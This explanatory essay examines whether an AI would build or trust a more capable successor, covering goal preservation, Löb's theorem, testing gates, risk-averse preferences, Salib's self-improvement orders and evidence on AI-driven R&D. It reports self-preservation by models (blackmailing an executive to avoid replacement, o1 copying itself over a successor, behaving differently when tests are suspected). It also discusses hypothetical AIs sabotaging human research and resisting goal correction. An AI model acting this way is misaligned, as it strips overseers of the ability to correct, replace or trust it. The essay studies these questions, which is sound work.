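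Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself will also choose optimally by the original goal, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

Gans's paperclip AI has to be realistic in this sense. A hedonistic AI might choose to become a power-seeker if it expected to score well on its new goal, and an ignorant AI might become one without noticing. Everitt and colleagues warn that building an agent to maximise its score at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, gives it an incentive to make the hedonistic kind of change. A realistic agent, however, will resist its designers' attempts to correct its goal if they gave it the wrong one.

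The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. It therefore shows that a realistic AI will try to preserve its goal, but not whether the AI can do so.

### Proving that a successor is safe

An AI would have the best reason to trust its successor if it could prove that the successor would behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explored this idea in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor much like itself, which can approve another, and so on.

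Consider an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but can think of better actions. It can't check each of those actions in advance, because a successor whose every move it could foresee would hardly be cleverer than it is. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will do only what it has proved to be safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
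3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The maker can establish the first line by inspecting the successor's design. To establish the second when the successor uses the same rules of proof, the maker has to show that those rules never prove anything false. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. A consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these rules prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X.

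To see why, let X be any claim at all, such as "flooding the factory is safe". Suppose a system accepts that if it can prove X, then X is true. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that means "if the system can prove L, then X is true". The system can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove L. I can then also prove that I have a proof of L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting the two together gives me a proof of X.
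2. So if I can prove L, I can prove X.
3. I accept that if I can prove X, then X is true. So if I can prove L, then X is true.
4. But that is just what L means, so I have now proved L.
5. Since I can prove L, X is true.

The system has proved that flooding the factory is safe using only its trust in its own proofs. It could prove any other claim the same way, so its proofs are worthless as evidence.

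An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker rules than its own. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, and eventually the rules can't be weakened any further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but none that would suit a real agent. One leaves the agent believing that a standard theory of mathematics contradicts itself.

But most decisions don't require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents could trust their successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with the same research, mentions a limited result for agents that can't finish every calculation they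 start. According to *Abram Demski*, a MATS profile for prospective research students, Demski's more recent work is closer to the situation of AI developers. He models human scientific progress as one reasoner and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

Löb's theorem might therefore stop an AI from ever building a successor if the AI has to be certain of keeping control, as Gans required in his blog post. An AI that accepts a high probability of keeping control can ignore the theorem, but it still has to work out that probability.

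### Testing a successor

The obvious way for an AI to find out whether its successor shares its goal is to test the successor before handing anything over. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied how reliable such a test could be. They imagine an automatic gate that examines each proposed successor and always reaches a decision. Ideally, it would accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

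They proved that no gate can do this for all possible programs. Suppose a candidate successor contains a copy of the gate and uses it to work out whether the gate will accept the candidate. The candidate then performs badly if it will be accepted and well if it will be rejected, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

Two easier tasks are also impossible. No program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, because the list can include a candidate that makes the search fail. A program that makes random choices also cannot judge every candidate correctly at least two thirds of the time. If it could, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of those choices and take the majority answer, which would make it a perfect gate, and a perfect gate cannot exist.

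Moser and colleagues say that their methods are classical and that the basic result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. The result is also less discouraging for a cautious AI than it sounds. A gate can avoid ever accepting a bad successor by rejecting some good ones too, or, in the extreme case, by rejecting everything. An AI that feared betrayal would accept missing a few improvements. It also would not deliberately build a successor that did the opposite of whatever the gate predicted. But training might produce a similar successor by accident if it rewarded candidates for passing the test and they became able to recognise it.

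Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can be fully reliable if it tests a limited list of candidates on their performance over a limited time, but this does not guarantee how they will perform afterwards. Suppose a paperclip AI tests each successor for an hour. The original makes 100 paperclips an hour, and its machines last 300 days. Each new generation makes one more paperclip an hour but wears out the machines ten days sooner. All ten successors pass the test, and hourly output rises to 110, but the total over the life of the machines falls from 720,000 paperclips to 528,000. Moser and colleagues construct a similar chain of updates in which the tested score rises at every step while the true score falls.

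### Passing on a trait without finding it

Salib's argument suggests that an AI must locate its goal in its weights before it can pass the goal on. An experiment with language models casts some doubt on this. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any answers that contained anything but numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

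Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model that learned from the remaining numbers still picked up some of the malice.

The effect mostly vanished when the two models started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any task tends to bring it closer to the teacher in other ways too. Training on the same numbers does not have this effect when the starting weights differ.

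An AI might therefore give a successor its own preferences by having it imitate a large amount of its output, without knowing where those preferences are stored or even what they are. This would be useful for a successor built from the same weights, but less so for a new model built from scratch, which is how developers have made many of their largest gains in ability. The successor would also need further training to become more capable than its maker, and this could change its goal again. A preference shown in a one-word answer about owls is also very different from a goal that guides an AI through years of work.

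### Whether AIs have an advantage

Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as for people. This seems too pessimistic when the successor is only a small improvement. Besides training a successor on its own output, an AI could run thousands of copies of itself, some as researchers and others as experimental subjects. It could also ask copies to judge a successor's behaviour, whereas people have to explain to an AI what they value or hope that it learns from examples. Some goals, such as counting paperclips, are also easier to specify than human wellbeing, but an AI that came to value something odd during training might find its goal as hard to describe as people find theirs.

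A participant in an online discussion of Gans's argument warned that copies of an AI might not agree on what they want, because the same network can behave like different characters in different conversations. The AI would need to resolve any such disagreement before asking the copies to judge a successor.

These advantages shrink as the gap between maker and successor grows. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes three levels that self-improving AI might reach. At the lowest, it is a much stronger version of today's AI and acts mainly through computers. At the next, it runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways that people can follow. At the highest, it thinks about the world in terms that people can't grasp, and asking people for guidance would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doesn't know which level to expect and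 doubts that anyone has a good way to find out.

He is writing about people, but an initial AI could be in the dog's position relative to a successor at the highest level. It might be unable to tell whether the successor's plans served its goal, however many copies of itself it consulted.

Conitzer also criticises the idea that people could leave alignment research entirely to AI. Building the AI that takes over the research would be people's last piece of alignment work, and they would have to get it right by themselves. An initial AI that expected its successor to solve the problem for later generations would face the same difficulty, because it could rely on the successor's help only if it had already passed on its goal.

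AIs therefore probably have an easier task than people when the successor is a modest improvement built from their own weights. But there is little reason to think they would do much better than people when the successor is far more capable or is trained from scratch.

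## When an AI would refrain and when it would take the risk

An AI that can only partly rely on its successor has to decide how much reliability is enough. Gans considers only the extremes. In the proof of Proposition 3 in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, a power-accumulation AI always betrays its maker, and in his blog post the maker must be completely certain of keeping control before it goes ahead. A real AI would probably be unsure whether its successor would be loyal.

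### How likely loyalty has to be

Let p be the probability that the helper is loyal, meaning that it takes what people hold and hands over whatever it hasn't spent. In the running example, the paperclip AI has 10 units of metal, and each unit makes one paperclip. People hold 100 units, and outranking all of them uses up 30. A loyal helper therefore gives the AI 10 + 100 − 30 = 80 paperclips, while a disloyal one leaves it with none. Building a research AI instead would give it 16 paperclips.

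An AI that values each paperclip equally compares the average number of paperclips from each choice. Creating the power-accumulation AI yields 80p paperclips on average, which is more than 16 if p is above 0.2. The first AI would therefore create it even if it thought betrayal was three times as likely as loyalty (p = 0.25).

The threshold depends on how much the AI could gain. In the example where gaining power takes a lot of resources, a loyal helper nets only 31.25 units, so the AI ends up with 41.25 paperclips and p must exceed 0.39. But if the AI first builds the researcher and then uses the new method on the stolen metal, it can make 156 paperclips, and p only has to exceed about 0.1.

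An early reader of Gans's column objected that an AI that values each paperclip equally will improve itself if it sees any chance of keeping its goal, because success would be worth so much more than a few paperclips from one factory. If a loyal helper would bring in enough for a trillion paperclips, a chance of about 1 in 62 billion that the helper is loyal would justify the risk.

The same reader saw another reason for the AI to hurry. People have broadly similar values, so someone who isn't sure they've solved alignment can ask others to check, or wait for someone else to solve it. A paperclip AI probably has nobody to wait for, because no one else will build a superintelligence that makes paperclips.

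### An AI that can have enough

Now suppose the AI has no use for more than 20 paperclips. A loyal helper is then worth 20 to it instead of 80, and p has to exceed 16/20, or 0.8. If the factory owner gave it 12 units of metal instead of 10, the AI could make all 20 paperclips with the researcher's help, and no probability of loyalty would make the gamble worthwhile. (This assumes that the AI really is satisfied at 20 and doesn't want the rest of the world's metal for machines to check its count.)

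In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines AIs that want to make copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is low, the AI would rather have a trillionth of the universe for certain than a 10 per cent chance of all of it, because a trillionth has room for every copy it wants. If the maximum number of copies would fill the universe, the AI prefers the gamble.

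If the maximum is far above that, the AI's best hope may be that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources, even if this is extremely unlikely. The AI might be able to look for that physics without controlling most of the universe, so Salamon thinks it could also turn out to be fairly cautious.

Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* argues that very different goals lead to caution about resources, with few exceptions. A cautious AI would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win a conflict. The paperclip AI may be an exception, since twice as much metal makes twice as many paperclips. Most people are cautious. Salamon describes a choice between a certain happy life in the United States and a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Most people apparently choose the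 happy life.

An AI could also value each extra paperclip a little less than the last, without ever reaching a point where more are useless. If u(w) is the value it places on w paperclips, the general rule is that it goes ahead when

p > [u(16) − u(0)] / [u(80) − u(0)].

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value resources roughly according to the formula u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where a higher α means more caution. If w counts paperclips and α = 0.1, then 16 paperclips are worth about 0.8 and 80 are worth almost 1, so p again has to exceed about 0.8. Since u never exceeds 1, the threshold is still about 0.8 even if a loyal helper would bring in a trillion paperclips. The early reader's objection therefore doesn't apply to an AI like this.

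It is uncertain whether developers could produce a risk-averse AI. They can offer an AI a choice between gambles worth a few dollars, but not between gambles worth the whole world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes experiments that made Qwen3-8B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, choose cautiously when the stakes were low, to see whether it would also be cautious when they were astronomical. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly in initial experiments of this kind. The choices were hypothetical, and an AI that could really take over the world might behave differently.

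### Paying an AI to hold back

If an AI is cautious, people may be able to make restraint more attractive by paying for it. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI with α = 0.01 per dollar that has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If the attempt fails, it gets nothing. People offer to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will keep their word. A payment of x dollars is enough if

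0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which works out at about $394. That is the present value of all future payments, and it comes to roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that valued each dollar equally would demand more than half the universe, and might not believe anyone who promised it that much.

*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an AI can consistently prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of everything, even though this looks foolish. It also argues that nobody could exploit these preferences with a series of bets, so the AI would have no obvious reason to give them up. More caution is not always better, because with a much higher α the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than take the 51 per cent chance of $394.

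Payment works only if the AI thinks people are more likely to pay than it is to win. Salamon describes three ranges of power. A weak AI is no threat, and one in the middle range has something to gain from a deal. A very powerful AI is more likely to succeed in escaping than people are to keep their promise, so it has no reason to accept a deal.

Gans's argument could widen the middle range. Suppose an AI is sure it could defeat everyone if it had a loyal helper, but thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that the helper would be loyal. Its chance of taking the universe is then 70 per cent, so people can make a deal with it if it thinks they are at least slightly more than 70 per cent likely to keep their word. An AI that had no reason to fear people might therefore still hold back because it didn't trust its own helper.

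### An AI with little to lose

So far, the paperclip AI was sure to make 16 paperclips if it left the power-accumulation AI switched off. But people might shut the paperclip AI down anyway, perhaps because they have a better model or have noticed that it cares too much about paperclips. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of this, and that it would then make nothing, holding back is worth only 1.6 paperclips on average. It will switch on the power-accumulation AI if p exceeds 1.6/80, or 0.02.

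The table gives the threshold for both kinds of AI, assuming that people could no longer shut down an AI once it has a loyal and successful helper.

| Chance of shutdown if the AI holds back | Values each paperclip equally | Has no use for more than 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

An easy-to-satisfy AI is much safer than a hard-to-satisfy one, but only if it expects to survive. If it faces a 90 per cent chance of shutdown, it takes a bigger risk than a hard-to-satisfy AI would take if people left that AI alone. *Risk-Averse AIs* makes the same point about misaligned AIs in general.

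Several readers of Salib's argument thought that real AIs might be in this position. One reader said they would themselves create a child far more powerful than they were, with only a rough copy of their values, if the alternative was the destruction of everything they cared about. Another thought an AI facing competition or possible shutdown would accept some risk of a bad successor, because doing nothing would also carry a large risk.

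The threat of shutdown can also deter an AI if being shut down depends on what it does. Suppose people leave a well-behaved AI running, but if it builds a power-accumulation AI, they have a 50% chance of catching the new AI in time and shutting both down. An AI that values each paperclip equally then takes the risk only if p exceeds 0.4, rather than 0.2, and one that wants only 20 paperclips never takes it.

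Rivals have much the same effect as an unconditional shutdown. If another AI is likely to seize the metal anyway, the paperclip AI gives up little by gambling it. Rivals also make it more likely that at least one AI misjudges the risk. Suppose the true chance that a successor would be loyal is 0.1, and fifty AIs estimate it separately, each willing to go ahead only if the chance is above 0.2. All of them should hold back. But if each has a 5 per cent chance of overestimating loyalty enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. Some AIs might also not care whether their successors share their goals, and they would have no reason to wait.

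### Salib's six orders

Salib's argument is about when an AI would become able to make this kind of judgement. Salib wrote his paper in May 2023, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published it a year later. Gans assumes that the AI already has the necessary understanding, but Salib divides it into three abilities, which an AI might acquire at different times:

- It can improve itself.
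- It can see the risk that an improved AI would have different goals.
- It can align an improved AI with its own goals.

Salib rates how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be for people, then asks what the world would have to be like for that order to be likely, and rates the danger again.

| Order in which the abilities arise | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order is likely |
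|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align the result | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| 2. Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High | Low |
| 3. See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low | Low |
| 4. See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low | Low |
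| 5. Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| 6. Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

In the first order, the danger depends heavily on timing. Salib expects the AI to pause at some intermediate level of capability once it sees the risk. One reader objected that if the AI had been improving itself for two years by then, it might already be so capable that a pause would help nobody.

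### Whether it would see the risk first

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because an AI will usually solve easier problems before harder ones. To improve itself on purpose, an AI has to know that it has goals and understand that a more capable agent might pursue them in unexpected ways. That understanding is most of what it needs to see the risk, but improving itself also requires skill at machine learning research.

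He thinks alignment is harder still. Apparently, few kinds of capable AI are aligned, so anyone looking for a way to build an aligned one will probably first find many ways to build capable AIs with the wrong goals.

Humans fit this ranking. Nearly everyone can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, and Salib cites *Terminator 2* as a popular explanation. Only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and none has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk one AI poses to another, but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

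In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that Salib's paper would make its own prediction more likely to come true, because the next generation of models would presumably be trained on it and learn that self-improvement was dangerous.

An AI that has read about a risk may still not take it into account. A participant in an online discussion of self-improvement gave the example of an AI agent that has to speed up some low-level code. The agent would reorder the operations and test the results, but would be very unlikely to ask whether someone might use the code to train a rival. GPT-4's ability to explain the danger when asked is therefore weak evidence that an AI would think of it while working on something else.

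An AI might also improve itself with very little understanding. One reader of Salib's argument imagined an AI with plenty of computing power that tries changes almost at random until one works and makes the next easier to find. Salib accepts that improvement could happen by luck or through outside selection, but thinks it would be less reliable than deliberate research. Still, natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding. It was extremely slow, but a computer can try and test changes much faster than animals can reproduce.

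Salib himself gave another example. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that a model like GPT-4 might help produce its successor by writing large amounts of text for it to learn from, so an AI might not need to be an elite computer scientist to improve itself. This weakens his argument that an AI would see the risk before it could improve itself, because a model can write training text without considering what the next model will want.

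Salib calls it a serious danger that people might use narrow AIs with no awareness of their own goals to improve other AIs. He doesn't count this as self-improvement, since the AI isn't acting on a goal of its own. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means his argument doesn't apply to one of the easiest ways for AI to become more capable.

### Why the dangerous orders might be good news

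Salib's most surprising claim, in the last column of the table, concerns the fourth, fifth and sixth orders, in which AIs learn to align a successor before they learn to improve themselves. Salib argues that this is likely only if alignment is easier than making AI more capable. In that case, people should be able to solve alignment soon, because they can already make AI more capable.

In the second, fifth and sixth orders, an AI solves alignment before it sees the risk. Alignment would then have to happen more or less by accident as AIs became more capable. Salib can't think of a mechanism that would reliably align an AI with whoever built it. He thinks it more plausible that any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover the same moral truths, which would be good for people if those truths matched human values.

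Both arguments assume that alignment is about equally hard for everyone. But as one reader pointed out, an AI that has learned to align a successor with itself is not necessarily aligned with people. If AIs find alignment easier than people do, they could solve their version of the problem while people were still working on theirs. A likely fifth order would then be as dangerous as it first looked. AIs probably do have some advantage when the successor is only a modest improvement.

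The same reader thought that the wrong AIs would succeed first, because caution would hold back the ones people most wanted to succeed. A goal like making paperclips is simpler than a goal like looking after people, so it might be easier to pass on to a successor. Suppose a paperclip AI is 90 per cent sure of its successor's loyalty, while an AI that cares about people is only 50 per cent sure. If both require 80 per cent, only the paperclip AI goes ahead.

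Another reader doubted that simplicity matters so much. If the main difficulty is getting a successor to adopt any intended goal, passing on a goal with a hundred parts might not be much easier than passing on one with a thousand. A goal learned in training may also be messier than "make paperclips" suggests. These replies weaken the objection, but the paperclip AI needs only a small advantage if its confidence is already close to the threshold.

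### A plateau at human level

If the third order is the right one, the first AIs able to improve themselves will decline to do so. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way", once AIs can do every kind of mental work as well as an average person. The usual prediction is that progress will speed up sharply at this point.

Salib thinks a plateau would be good for people. People and the AIs would have roughly equal abilities and be working on roughly equally hard problems, so people would have a real chance of solving alignment first. They could then align the existing AIs, which would build only successors that were also aligned with people.

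He names two ways people could waste this opportunity. They might build superhuman AIs themselves, without waiting for AIs to do it. Or they might run millions of human-level AIs and let them work together freely, which could have the same effect. AI systems have since begun to help build their successors, so the prediction is becoming testable.

The plateau might also be shorter than Salib expects, even if AIs get their way. An AI that values each paperclip equally doesn't need a guarantee before it takes the risk. In the running example, it stops waiting when p passes 0.2, and it may never have to fully solve alignment. Salib writes as though an AI would wait until it had solved alignment, and in the podcast he often speaks of what an AI can guarantee.

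An AI could also build more capable successors in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that each generation of AIs would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next. AIs might also find it easier than people do to interpret other AIs' minds.

Improving in small steps lowers the risk at each step, but the risk accumulates. Suppose each generation has a 98 per cent chance of passing its goal on intact. The chance that the original goal has survived is just above 80 per cent after 11 generations and just above 20 per cent after 79. An AI that wanted only 20 paperclips might therefore accept 11 steps, and one that valued each paperclip equally might accept 79. Both could become much more capable before stopping.

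Salib still sees reason for concern. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that a human-level AI might solve alignment before people do, and that "there are no guarantees". He thought his argument should make people a little less willing to consider drastic measures, such as bombing data centres, and a little more hopeful about ordinary safety testing, which would have more time to work if progress was slower.

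### Whether AIs could hold back together

Even if all AIs would prefer to wait, they might not trust one another to do so. Salib compares this to the position of American AI companies, which say that if they stopped, Chinese companies would continue.

Suppose two paperclip AIs each put the chance of a loyal helper at 0.15. If one AI holds back, the other would make 12 paperclips on average by building a power-accumulation AI, less than the 16 it would get from research. But if one builds, the other loses everything by holding back and might average 5 paperclips by building too.

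| | The other AI holds back | The other AI builds |
|---|---|---|
| This AI holds back | 16 | 0 |
| This AI builds | 12 | 5 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each AI does best by copying the other, so both could settle on holding back or both on building. In this example, an AI should hold back if it thinks the other has at least a 56 per cent chance of doing so. If the AIs put the chance of loyalty at 0.25, building while the other holds back yields 20. Each AI then does better by building no matter what the other does, so mutual trust is no longer enough and they would need some way to bind themselves to holding back.

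Salib thinks AIs may be better than people at solving coordination problems. They could show each other their code to reveal what they intended. An AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could predict the copy's choice from its own. And at first there might be very few AIs able to improve themselves, perhaps only one, whereas several dozen human research labs around the world would have to agree on a pause.

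The first method works only if AIs can understand each other's code, which Salib acknowledges may be difficult. Copies are not much help when several companies have each trained a different model. The advantage of small numbers would also disappear as people built more AIs, which could end the cooperation.

Salib suggests that AIs might deal with this last problem by preventing people from improving AI as well. They could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware or produce false results. He says they might do this because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten existing AIs as well as people, and because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He describes the possible result as AIs preventing people from destroying themselves.

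The second motive could just as well push an AI the other way. If people are about to replace it, it has little to lose, so the same fear that leads it to sabotage a rival's training could lead it to risk building its own successor.

The sabotage would also be dangerous even if it worked. An AI that could secretly spoil research for years would already be beyond human control. The plateau is good for people only if they can use the time to solve alignment first. But the AI would have a reason to spoil alignment research along with the rest, because people who solved alignment could use the solution to change its goals.

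One reader asked what would happen after such a pause, which seemed unlikely to last. According to Salib, the AIs would keep working on how to align a successor with themselves, and would resume improving themselves once they knew how. People would then face more capable AIs without having had a fair chance to prepare.

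## What AI systems that help build their successors have done

Gans and Salib both imagine an AI that decides whether to build its successor. At AI companies in 2026, people make that decision, while AI systems do a large and growing share of the work. The record can therefore test only parts of the argument. We can learn from it whether AI systems help build a successor when people ask them to, how they react to one they didn't choose, and whether they can gain power without building a specialist AI to get it.

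### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic counts as Claude "leading" the work, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it at AL5.

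An AI can "lead" a task without choosing it. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out whether a new way of filtering training text makes models better. Claude writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. Claude has led the task, but the researcher picked the question and will decide whether to use the new method. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem itself, test a solution and put it into use. An AI with its own views about successors would have the most room to act on them at that level.

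Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is itself risky. The index also measures shares of work, and a quarter of the work could produce much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

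In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

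Outsiders can try a small version of this. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could with the computing power available to it, and it did. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and tested many changes, apparently with some success. He gave it no details about how to do either task.

The AI's readiness to help is weak evidence for or against Gans's argument, because the new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, and even a very cautious paperclip AI could safely train a weak model.

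### How much faster progress has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better outside evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The measure is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

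The full uncertainty is larger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that share very uncertain. If that share is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times. Most of the help came from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

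Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public evidence about automated AI research in general as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

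METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

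### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off the runaway process that Good predicted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what that process would require. The paper calls it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating even if companies add no more researchers or computing power.

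Their main feedback loop has three links. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to train a model of the same ability. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

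Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

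Suppose a one-point improvement in a model makes research 10 per cent more productive. Algorithms eventually become 10 per cent more efficient, which adds about 0.6 of a point to the next model. That gain adds about 0.4 of a point to the model after that, and the effect dies away. If each point instead makes research 20 per cent more productive, the first point adds about 1.2 points to the next model, which add about 1.4 to the one after, and the gains keep growing.

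To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, or about 9 per cent a point. To reach 15 per cent a point, the gain would have to be about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, especially as they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

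Two months later, The Indian Express reported that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with the previous model, Claude Mythos 5. The newer model is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it is 18 points ahead, the twelvefold gain is again slightly below the threshold of 15 per cent a point. The recent doubling is more worrying, because it amounts to 19 per cent a point if the new model is only four points ahead of Mythos 5. But these numbers come from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, and faster engineers may still spend much of the day waiting for experiments to finish.

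METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with the calculation. Companies have kept adding computing power and staff, but the condition concerns what would happen if they stopped.

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that fades like this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so it might get much better at improving algorithms before it gets better at most other work.

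Gans and Salib would want to add another term to this model, because it assumes that research effort rises whenever capability does, whether or not an AI chooses to help. If AIs became reluctant to help as they came to understand the risk, each extra point of capability would add less to research, and might eventually add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution from each point is growing, which counts against widespread reluctance so far, although the evidence for this growth comes largely from what staff say about their own productivity.

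### How models react to being replaced

Some researchers have directly tested how AI models react to a successor. In 2025, Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers control of the email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model has a goal that conflicts with the company's new strategy, and the emails show that an executive will have it replaced that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

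In a variation, some models still used blackmail even though the new model would pursue the same goal as the old one. Gans's paperclip AI would not have resisted replacement in this case, because its successor would make just as many paperclips. The models may have been acting to stay in operation for reasons separate from the goal they were given, or they may have been acting out a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine.

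This test makes it hard to tell those explanations apart, because the researchers designed the situation so that harmful action was almost the only way for the model to prevent its replacement. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably a test. The high rates therefore don't show how often a model would do this in real use, and good behaviour in an obvious test is only weak evidence that it would behave well there.

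An earlier test found much less resistance. According to OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), outside evaluators let o1 discover that a model with different goals was about to replace it. In 2 per cent of trials, o1 tried to copy itself over the new model.

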